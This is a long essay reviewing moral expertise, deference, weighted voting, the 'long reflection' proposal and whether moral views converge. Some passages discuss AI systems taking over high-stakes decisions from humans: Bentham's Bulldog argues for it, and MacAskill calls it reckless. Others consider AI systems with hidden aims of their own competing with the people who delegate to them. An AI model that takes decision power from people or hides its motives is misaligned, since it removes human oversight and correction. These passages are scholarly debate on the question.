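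In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and members of the public. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The experiment tested consistency, so its result does not depend on any view about which verdicts were right.

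Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors about their moral views and behaviour in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from the other groups. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most matters, though this time they reported eating less meat.

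These results are a good reason not to give ethicists extra votes, but they are limited evidence about ethicists' judgment, since people can fail to act on a correct view. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking. If eating meat is wrong, the American ethicists judged that question better than their colleagues did but failed to act on it, and otherwise they judged it worse. We can't use the survey to determine who judged better without first knowing whether eating meat is wrong.

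### Taking someone else's word for it

Even if moral experts exist and we can find them, it may be a mistake to defer to them. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether eating meat is permissible. Few people would object if he took a friend's word that animals can suffer. But it seems odd for him to believe that eating meat is wrong only because his friend says so.

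Hills explains this by distinguishing knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to similar cases, such as leather or eggs. A friend can tell her the conclusion, but she needs practice to develop the ability to reason this way. Hills also thinks that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and a friend's say-so is not one of those reasons.

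This matters for a whole society too. If most citizens came to reject slavery because a respected panel told them to, they would hold the right view as what Mill called a dead dogma, and they might not recognise a new form of forced labour.

But deference is often better than relying on one's own judgment. Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he cannot see why. Hills agrees that people with biased or unreliable judgment may have good reason to defer. The women Peter defers to need to be reliable about sexism, not about every moral question. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that a belief taken on trust can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would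 not give anyone more understanding.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity more simply, as suspicion of deferring to someone who is no better placed than oneself. This fits Peter's case well, since the women have experience he lacks. It suggests that weight should depend on the question and that nobody should count as an expert on morality in general, which is close to Longino's tempered equality.

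### Why expertise might not give anyone the right to rule

Estlund accepts that some people have better moral and political judgment than others, but he denies that this entitles them to more power. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replies to anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, whether Catholics may rule a country would depend only on whether they are right about what the laws should be, and Catholics with enough power could decide for themselves that they are. He concludes that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, including those who are mistaken.

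Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. A patient can object to an incompetent surgeon without accepting that the best surgeon may operate on whomever she likes. This is a fair reply to the charge of fallacy, but someone still has to decide who is incompetent, and reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan concedes this, and thinks that universal and restricted suffrage are both unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less so.

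Estlund's other objection is that any test of competence may hide a bias. He grants that education helps people rule well, other things being equal, but the people who get an education may differ from everyone else in ways that cancel the benefit. If they are mostly rich, white or male, a society could give the extra votes to a representative sample of educated people instead. But the sample might still contain a higher proportion of racists than the general population, which nobody can reliably test for, or have some defect that no one has thought of. Estlund believes that a reasonable person could suspect this, given the history of privileged voters, and that the suspicion is enough to defeat the proposal.

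Objections can meet that standard easily, and it rules out more than Mill's scheme. Estlund also uses it against the idea that victims of injustice have special insight into justice, because injustice may also have damaged their judgment. Anderson's case for listening to protesters still holds, because she wants the powerful to hear evidence they have been missing, which doesn't require giving protesters extra votes.

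In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens put the worry about bias in statistical terms. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Political knowledge could work in the same way. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to anyone's chance of voting correctly, and that without it, affluent people vote correctly 45% of the time and everyone else 60%. If only affluent people acquire the knowledge, informed voters will be right 55% of the time and uninformed voters 60%. A test of knowledge would then select the worse voters, even though knowledge improves the voting of everyone who has it. Ingham and Wiens conclude that without a direct measure of correct voting, we have no reason to expect that restricting the vote would improve decisions, though they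 do not claim that universal suffrage makes better ones.

Brennan's *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018) replies that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid it altogether. Enlightened preference voting is a likely example. Everyone votes, takes a short quiz and reports their income, race, sex and other demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz. This stops affluent voters from gaining influence just because more of them are well informed. But poor people who do well on the quiz may differ from other poor people in more than knowledge, so the problem that Ingham and Wiens describe could recur within each group.

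Mulligan hopes to avoid insulting comparisons between citizens by keeping everyone's weight secret, perhaps even from the voters. This might spare people's feelings, but Mill required that people be able to understand why influence is unequal and see that the reasons are just. Nobody could check whether a secret weight was fair, and a voter with a negative weight would unknowingly help the side they voted against.

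Democracies already accept some unequal influence for the sake of better decisions. Borgebund and Matravers (2024), in *Judicial Review, Plural Weighted Voting, and Democracy*, examine the claim that courts with the power to strike down laws are no easier to justify than plural voting, because both sacrifice political equality for better outcomes. They find none of the obvious distinctions between them convincing. When the US Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide, nine judges overrode the opinion of most of the public. Anyone who welcomes that ruling but rejects extra votes for the educated has to explain the difference. One possible answer is that judges, unlike voters with extra votes, must publish their reasons and apply a constitution they did not write.

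### Influence earned through reputation

People can also give more weight to better judges without any official scheme. Mill hoped that in a well-designed parliament, outnumbered groups would gain more influence than their numbers gave them, through "weight of character and strength of argument". In a village, neighbours will bring their next quarrel to someone who has settled several fairly. Each of them decides how much to trust her, and can stop trusting her after one bad decision. In models of how opinions spread, the share of attention one person gives another is called a trust weight.

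Reputation avoids Estlund's question about who made the expert boss, because nobody has to obey the expert. People also don't have to agree on a test of good judgment. A devout farmer may trust the priest, and a sceptical one the schoolteacher. If the priest is wrong, he misleads only his followers. Formal weights apply one standard to everybody, so a mistake in the standard affects every decision until someone changes it. The people with the most weight will usually have the most say over whether to change it.

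But people can gain reputations through wealth, confidence, good looks or high office as well as by judging well. In Buchanan's example, a child picks up a mistaken fear of a minority from the respected adults of the town. Informal influence also has no limit like Mill's. A popular preacher can have more influence over an election than any graduate with three votes, and opponents cannot remove that influence by repealing a law.

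A designer could make reputations more accurate without assigning weights. For example, newspapers might print columnists' past predictions beside their latest articles, along with any important changes of mind and the reasons for them. Readers could then see which columnists understand the effects of policies and which admit mistakes. They would still have to judge for themselves whether a columnist's moral claims were right, such as the claim that murderers deserve to die.

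## The case for a protected period of reflection

Readers who trust the wrong columnist can change their minds later, but that may be too late if someone has already made an irreversible decision. If people settled other star systems, for example, no government on Earth could recall them, and they would take the morality of their time with them. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill therefore propose a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what kind of future is best before taking irreversible steps.

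### Safety first, then debate

MacAskill described the idea in two 2018 podcast interviews, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the main passages. In one interview he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. As *What is existential security* explains, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) places the reflection between two other phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or some other permanent disaster is low and stays low. After the reflection, it sets out to achieve its potential.

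Safety has to come first because small risks add up over a long period of reflection. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a 10,000-year debate. If it were one in a million a year, the chance of surviving would be 99%.

MacAskill wants people to spend the reflection doing only what seems good on almost any moral view, such as learning more about the world and getting better at empathy and cooperation. He doesn't want them to commit to one moral theory, or even one method of doing ethics. If some disagreements never went away, they could compromise, perhaps by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss.

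In the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord says he pictures the long reflection as the same messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has improved morality over thousands of years. He doesn't want a formal structure for the debate because he fears that formal rules could leave people stuck. The long reflection would therefore mainly give other methods, such as open argument, citizens' assemblies and moral experiments, time to work.

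### The argument from undiscovered moral error

MacAskill's main argument starts from moral mistakes that people in the past made with confidence. Aristotle was brilliant, ahead of his time on many questions and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes a challenge from the philosopher Evan Williams to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for irrelevant reasons, start unnecessary wars and routinely torture prisoners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first without a grave moral error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that one of our errors may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about.

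Aristotle and modern people disagree about slavery, so at least one side is wrong. Intelligence and sincere effort are therefore not enough to prevent serious moral error, and anti-realists can accept this too. The argument doesn't assume that our own views are right, which matters because any society whose morals have changed will think its ancestors were mistaken, whether or not its own views are better.

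The case for waiting also depends on reflection being able to find some of these errors, and on the delay doing little harm by comparison. MacAskill accepts that anyone who thinks moral philosophy cannot make progress will reject his conclusion. To support the second premise, he compares humanity to a person choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

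### Separating reflection from rivalry

Even with thousands of years to reflect, people might spend them competing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that competition changes what people value. It pushes them to become good at winning fights, to rely on whichever AI systems are available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread most easily. He wants deliberation to let them become the people they want to be and hold views they really believe. Competition can also give a view influence for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, a country that stops to consider whether conscription is wrong may lose a war to a neighbour that doesn't, and the winner's view of conscription then gains influence.

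The simplest remedy would be for rivals to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano thinks this is a lot to ask, because economic growth also gives an advantage later, so they would have to halt development as well as war. He would rather separate competition from reflection, so that competition continues without affecting what people conclude. People could leave AI systems to earn money, keep their owners safe and maintain their owners' influence, while they took their time to decide how to use it. This works only if the AI systems do what their owners want and can protect them from the effects of the competition. If the systems have aims of their own, people who delegate to them may end up competing with them.

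Rivals could also agree to respect one another's property and divide the resources of space peacefully, or limit themselves to safer forms of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. Christiano sees an advantage in agreeing early, while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. Once Alice knows she will be far stronger than Bob, she has less reason to promise him equal respect. But persuasion is hard to fit into any such arrangement, because people need to talk to one another to deliberate and can use the same conversations to manipulate one another.

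Christiano admits that competition also does some good because it punishes foolish ideas. A farming village that decided using manure was sinful would reconsider when its harvests failed, but it might never do so if machines fed it regardless. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these problems, raised a stronger version of this worry with Christiano. Dai suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that had them conquered others or lived better, and that the habits would decay without such pressure.

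Dai thought that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20%, with half of it coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither had data, and they disagreed mainly about whether most people eventually give up bad ideas without outside pressure.

Among the avoidable mistakes, Christiano worries most about lock-in. A person might adopt a poor view after a month of persuasive conversations and tell AI systems to enforce it forever, leaving no chance to reconsider. He doubts dictators are the main danger, because a global democracy could do the same. He would prefer to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, though he acknowledges that this is paternalistic. Someone would also have to decide which commitments to forbid, and that decision could be mistaken.

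### How disagreement among equals might help

If the people who control the future are all alike, they may reflect for centuries without hearing a serious objection. *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a future in which AI concentrates power in few hands. It examines how many powerholders, and how much variety in their values, would give the best chance of a nearly ideal outcome.

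A dictator would be badly placed to reflect, because everyone nearby would depend on the dictator's favour and have reason to agree. People with power of their own can argue with less risk. The essay estimates that most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several groups with different ideologies. The powerholders also have to spend time with one another, because they lose the benefit if each retreats to friends and AI systems that flatter them.

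The figure of ten to a hundred is not based on a calculation, and history suggests that numbers alone are not enough. The British House of Commons had 558 members for most of the eighteenth century. They argued constantly, and could do so as equals, but for generations they left the slave trade alone. Some profited from slavery, and none was enslaved. The essay assumes that any two powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the world's population, and concedes that this is least realistic for small groups. People who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds.

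Another argument is that rare values may need a champion who holds power. Suppose nearly everyone cares only about conscious experience but would also value some other kind of good if they noticed it. Someone in power who already cared about that good could have AI systems develop the best case for it and then try to persuade the others. People without power could try too, but they might lack the resources, and the powerful might not take them seriously.

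The more powerholders there are, the more likely it is that one of them is such a champion. According to the essay, this gain should run out at about 10,000 powerholders, because a group that large will probably include a "superreflector", someone who tells AI systems to build the strongest version of every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. A superreflector would find whatever the champions had to offer, and more.

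The essay's guess is that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people are superreflectors. If the rate is *r* and *N* powerholders are picked at random, the chance that at least one is a superreflector is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. At one in ten, ten powerholders give a 65% chance and a hundred make it almost certain. At one in 10,000, a hundred powerholders give only a 1% chance, and even 10,000 give 63%. A few dozen powerholders might therefore be plenty or far too few, depending on the rate, which nobody has measured.

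Forethought's essay warns that its results are very sensitive to such guesses. Its overall estimate of the best number, 10,000 to a million powerholders, also reflects how people with different values might interact. They can make exchanges that each thinks improve the world, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy what the others value. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of the wrong people to seize it, and the essay concludes that accounting for these would probably make the best number higher still.

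### Months or millennia

In 2018 MacAskill spoke of a 10,000-year period of reflection, but his 2026 essay "Viatopia" suggests that reflection might take little calendar time once superintelligent AI is available. *For A Deep Reflection* agrees, because AI systems could do an enormous amount of intellectual work quickly. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes letting participants decide how long they need. A global convention would meet for a month and might adopt a constitution that lasted only a year before the participants renegotiated it. They could finish within months or continue for thousands of years.

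Stefan Torges (2026), in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that AI can speed up only part of reflection. He distinguishes learning (coming to more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values and how one decides). AI systems could discover facts and arguments far faster than people. People would still need time to understand the discoveries, but they could act on them at once by deferring to systems that had repeatedly proved right.

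Becoming is different because a person does not change just by being told the result. Suppose an AI system simulates a man's future and predicts that, if he grew into a more complete person, he would stop wanting revenge. He still wants revenge after hearing this. The prediction may give him a reason to work on himself, but he has to do that work, which Torges thinks takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life. Another simulation, using a different method of reflection, might predict that he would come to care above all about making a certain kind of crystal, and there is no neutral rule for deciding which method to trust.

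A prediction of what he will actually choose would not help either. He learns nothing that helps him decide if it describes what he would have done anyway, and if hearing it causes him to act as predicted, the system has made the choice for him.

Moral realists face a version of the same problem, since someone can learn a moral truth and not care about it. Torges allows one exception: if moral facts exist and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating in itself, learning them would be enough. On other views, humanity could finish reflecting within months only by delegating nearly all of the reflection to AI, which would hand the future to wiser selves whom present people might find alien. He therefore regards the length of the reflection as a choice.

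His distinction fits some of the historical evidence. Many of the errors that concern Buchanan, such as false beliefs about a minority, are matters of learning, and AI could help correct them quickly if people believed it. Fuerstein is interested in changes that are closer to becoming, in which people start to see their neighbours differently by living beside them. American opinion on interracial marriage took decades to change, although the main arguments were available from the start.

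Torges gives a good reason to doubt that people can complete their own reflection in a few months, but that doesn't mean every good decision has to wait until they do. A woman who still wants revenge may reasonably follow a trusted friend's advice against it, just as Hills allows people with unreliable moral judgment to defer to others. A society could act quickly on questions that depend mostly on facts and wait longer on those that depend on who its members want to become. People will sometimes disagree about which kind of question they are facing, as they do about abortion.

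### Handing the decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog wants to do more than speed up the debate with AI, and proposes that people eventually let morally reflective AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The systems would keep examining moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. If they discovered moral truths, they would follow them. Otherwise they would act like a parliament in which each moral view had seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after ideal reflection.

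The case rests on the limits of human decision-makers. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people could, in principle, build AI systems that are more compassionate, scrupulous and intelligent than any human, and much faster. People often do what they believe to be wrong, and seldom ask what would be best before they act. They might also neglect digital minds, computer programs with experiences of their own, which could one day vastly outnumber humans. Systems that decided explicitly on moral grounds would be less likely to make that mistake.

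People should transfer power to the systems only once they have strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other motives. The systems would also have to be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They would need to be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and to have already proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

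The test of philosophical skill is the hardest to carry out. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' verdicts on cases shift with the order in which they see them. If a system reached a shocking moral conclusion, its examiners would have to decide whether it was a discovery or an error, with no established answers to check it against. A good record in running a company would not settle the question either.

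Many people would also object to losing control, even to a system with excellent judgment. Bentham's Bulldog answers that digital minds could lose far more if humans kept all the power, and that most people care little about distant galaxies. Humans could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources while AI systems directed the rest. Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the worry that the systems' values would become alien, arguing that human values will change drastically over long periods anyway unless someone locks them in.

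That reply treats all changes in values alike, but people often care how a change comes about. A father may accept that his grandchildren will disagree with him and still object if a stranger takes over their upbringing. In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, although he was sympathetic to moral realism. He wanted the systems to offer arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment or gave it up gradually over a very long time.

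### What it would take to prevent irreversible change

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because millions of small choices about where to live, what to build and how to raise children add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to undo. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that preventing this for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to world government. People would get used to a static world of debate and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

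In his replies to Dai's essay, Ord calls this a straw man and says that neither he nor MacAskill has ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They want to delay radical steps, such as creating superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low, have found a safer version or have learned that they cannot avoid the risk. Meanwhile, people could develop narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems.

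This answers the charge that the reflection would freeze society, but part of Hanson's objection remains. If ordinary change continues, people's values may drift for reasons unrelated to argument, as they do now. Even the narrower restrictions would need enforcement in every country for centuries, because a single group could create superintelligence or launch a ship. The enforcers would therefore have the kind of power needed for lock-in.

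Achieving safety may require irreversible decisions. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* records the objection that almost eliminating the risk of catastrophe would probably require large choices about global government and human enhancement, which are among the questions the reflection should discuss. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted by Aldred (2024) in *Long Reflection Reading List*, suggests that reflection may not be a distinct phase and could continue into the deep future as new questions arise. A society could then protect reflection separately for each irreversible decision, without finishing ethics first. But it would have to recognise those decisions in time, and Hanson's small correlated choices are easy to miss.

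### Human flaws that time does not fix

Dai thinks that the name "long reflection" misdescribes the problem, because it implies that people have merely lacked time to think. He lists flaws that he expects to persist even with AI assistance. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They are largely motivated by a wish for power and status, which they can gain only at one another's expense. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding arguments easily mislead them. They also don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it.

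If this is right, people could spend a ten-thousand-year debate competing for status, or end it early because everyone was too sure of the answer. Dai proposes a "long self-correction", in which humanity works on these flaws before it builds superintelligent AI or other extremely powerful technology, though he does not promise that the effort would succeed.

Ord replied that he sees the two as parts of the same project, and that Dai's list shows what people would have to fix along the way. They still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to deal with the urgent dangers first and then reflect. Dai doubts that anyone can make the process safe while people remain so flawed, so he expects real security only after most of the correction is complete.

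Both men base their hopes on the moral progress of the past few thousand years, which Dai calls mysterious. He may be too pessimistic, since historians can explain parts of it. Abolition, for example, came about partly because enslaved people rebelled, Quakers tolerated dissent, and the American Revolution divided the British elite. But these explanations don't show that progress will continue in a protected setting. Conflict contributed to abolition, and if Dai is right that rivalry kept people's reasoning in order, a period of reflection that suppressed both might remove some of what made earlier progress possible.

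### What waiting costs

Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. A delay of ten thousand years would then reduce it by 0.001%, and would be worthwhile if reflection improved the result by even a tenth of a percent. Ord estimates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve.

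Danger during the wait could do much more harm than the delay itself. Even a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would add up to about 1% over ten thousand years, a thousand times Christiano's figure for the delay. But reflection might lower the risk if it kept people from rushing into dangerous technology, so the comparison depends on what they would have done otherwise.

These calculations give most of the weight to people who do not exist yet. A patient with a fatal disease that superintelligent AI might have cured would die during a ten-year delay. MacAskill hopes that people could end poverty and other urgent problems before the reflection begins, and Ord would allow safer tools that might find some of the same cures. Anyone who gives special weight to people now alive will still put the loss from waiting at much more than a billionth a year.

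Delay might also slow moral learning. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats migration between societies as some evidence of which is better, but denies that faster economic growth or higher fertility shows that a society is morally better. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, objects that curbing growth and expansion could weaken the process that produces moral progress. A new settlement on another planet, for example, might try a way of life that no existing country would permit, but if it failed morally, its neighbours might be unable to stop it.

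Waiting also has the limitation that it keeps options open only for whoever is in charge at the end. Lukas Gloor, in a 2018 essay excerpted by MichaelA, makes this point about moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. He argues that if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people gain control. Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, but he considers it a weak reason to leave the prevention of suffering to later generations, who may be unable to do anything about it.

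## Whether moral views would converge at all

Keeping options open is worth more if careful reflection tends to bring people to the same moral views. If people who disagree today would disagree just as much after a thousand years of honest thought, a long reflection might show each of them what they value, but not what to do together. Open argument can also hardly favour one view in the long run if the same arguments lead different people to different conclusions.

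### Reasons to expect agreement

People often disagree about a policy because they expect different effects from it. Two people may disagree about euthanasia even though both would allow it if they were sure nobody would feel pressured to die. Better evidence could settle their dispute without changing their values. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people recognise once someone points them out.

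Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents a case for convergence before arguing that it is weak. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If Bostrom is right, some moral disputes may have lasted for centuries only because they are too hard for human brains, and more capable thinkers, including AI systems, might resolve them.

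But correcting an error does not always bring people's views closer together. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a man with three inconsistent beliefs: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He resolves the inconsistency by deciding that there is a difference. Someone else with the same three beliefs might decide instead that buying the suit is wrong. Both people would then be consistent, but they would disagree about whether they may buy the suit, which they used to agree on.

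A survey could show how much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Researchers could ask people for their view of euthanasia, then ask again, telling them to assume it would have specific effects. If the disagreement is mostly about facts, nearly everyone should give the same answer the second time. If opinion stayed just as divided, as it might over the death penalty, the optimists' case for convergence would be weaker.

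### Huemer's argument from history

The philosopher Michael Huemer believes that moral views have been converging for centuries, and that this is evidence for moral realism. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) describes a worldwide movement towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Slavery, which many societies once accepted, is illegal in every country.

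Huemer argues that these changes do not look like random drift, because they have gone in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every country, and fit a single outlook. He lists nine issues, including war, torture, women's suffrage and colonisation. If attitudes to each had moved at random and independently, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512.

Huemer's explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp mathematical truths, although emotion, upbringing and evolved biases often mislead them. In every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some, though rarely all, of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could more easily extend toleration to atheists.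 Huemer thinks reformers tend to prevail because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

He finds the same pattern in science. According to one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how it formed. If there are moral truths and people have even a limited ability to recognise them, we would expect early societies to disagree widely and later ones to converge slowly.

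A sceptic may say that most of us reject slavery only because we grew up in a culture that rejects it. Huemer answers that most of us also take the age of the Earth on trust, but we still know it because scientists worked it out by a reliable method. This reply works only if our culture's moral views also came from a reliable process, which depends on what caused the liberal trend.

### Other explanations of the trend

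The figure of 1 in 512 is evidence only against independent drift. If a single cause produced all nine changes, their agreement would not be a coincidence, and that cause might have nothing to do with moral truth. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, proposes self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being abused by their rulers, so they push for more liberal treatment whenever they have enough power. Cofnas thinks hunter-gatherers did this when they overthrew the dominant males who had ruled their bands. Farming then brought hierarchy back, and rulers with armies were much harder to resist. As societies became safer, people also found violence more disturbing and sympathised more readily with outsiders.

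Cofnas argues that we can explain convergence on liberalism without assuming that liberalism is true. People pursue their own interests whatever the moral truth is, and they evolved empathy because it helped their ancestors leave descendants. A moral realist could answer that empathy lets people notice that others matter, whatever it evolved for. The point about self-interest is harder to answer. Cofnas claims only that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism.

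Growing wealth is another possible explanation. Huemer rejects one version of it because aristocrats were rich and secure yet oppressed everybody else. But Hanson's blog post *Testing Moral Progress* points out that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. The behaviour of aristocrats is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a whole country grows rich. Hanson also doubts that there has been any convergence. Opinions have changed, but he sees no clear evidence that they vary less across the world than they did thousands of years ago.

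MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the trend might also be one wave of change that could have gone differently. For example, if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people raised with them might see that as progress. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that a realist has to show that people converged for the right reasons. Huemer's account of reformers attempts this, but it only partly fits the history of abolition. Condorcet and Wilberforce behaved much as he would predict, since they saw further than most people but then stopped short. But enslaved people did not need unusual powers of reasoning to object to slavery, and their rebellions had a large effect.

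The explanations predict different outcomes if conditions change. Suppose machines did nearly all the work, so that most people could no longer pressure the powerful by striking. Huemer's explanation would gain support if liberal values still survived for several generations, and Cofnas's would if they faded as ordinary people lost power. The treatment of animals is already a partial test, because animals cannot demand anything. Concern for them has spread, which self-interest does not explain, though empathy might. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

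### Why present agreement is weak evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, from an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They compare reaching one of these futures to sailing to a small, distant island, which would be simplest if most of the crew steered towards it. This would require what they call WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational), in which most people with power arrive at the correct moral view and care enough to act on it.

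They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it differed from what they expected. Someone who helps the poor because she believes this is best, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, lacks this motivation. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their draft readers thought that even a global dictator, under good conditions, would probably discover what was best and do it.

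The value that people with very different outlooks place on health, wealth and freedom gives only some reason for optimism about moral convergence, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. People can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. For example, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that what matters is getting what you want will both support a cure for malaria. But with far more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires. The second would think that these beings' lives lacked most of what makes life valuable.

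People also have reasons to agree in public, because they can lose friends, trade and sometimes their safety by expressing unpopular moral views. What they say under pressure can eventually become what they believe. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put the Church under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their views converged with those of other Americans in large part because of federal pressure.

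Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are similar now may diverge as people reflect more. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought's essay therefore describes reflection as at least partly a random walk through possible moral views, in which people who start with similar views tend to drift apart.

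In a simple model of how moral views change, a weak pull towards a common point matters far more in the long run than a large amount of random drift. Suppose that two people start together and each takes steps of equal length in random directions. After *n* steps, the typical (root mean square) distance between them is √(2*n*) steps, or about 4.5 after 10 steps, 45 after 1,000 and 450 after 100,000. But if each person also moves 1% of the way towards the same fixed point before each random step, the typical distance never exceeds about 10 steps, however long they continue.

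The picture of moral views drifting apart like walkers is persuasive only if nothing pulls them in the same direction. Good arguments, human nature or moral truth might do that, but so could a bad idea. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that some ideas may be so catchy that almost anyone who considers them will adopt them and be unable to give them up.

To test whether reflection draws moral views together, researchers could recruit people with very different views and have them reflect for a long time. The participants would have to reflect separately, since people who talk to one another may agree just to get along. If their views still grew closer, the cause would be something other than social pressure. A second group who started with similar views would show how much people's views drift.

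### A dilemma about truth and motivation

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread, accurate, motivational convergence (WAM-convergence) is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may seem strange, even alien, and demand things people do not want to do. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspect that the truth is demanding have a reason not to find out, much as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. If they are right, everyone might learn the truth and not change how they act.

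If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for people to converge on. They might still converge because they are all human, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think human nature leaves open too many details, which they call free parameters. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters have to decide which experiences count as happiness, how much each is worth, and what kinds of brain or computer would produce the most of it. People who also value knowledge or beauty have to decide how much happiness to give up for them.

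Small chances of disagreement add up over many such questions. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. With fifty questions, the chance is about 1 in 200.

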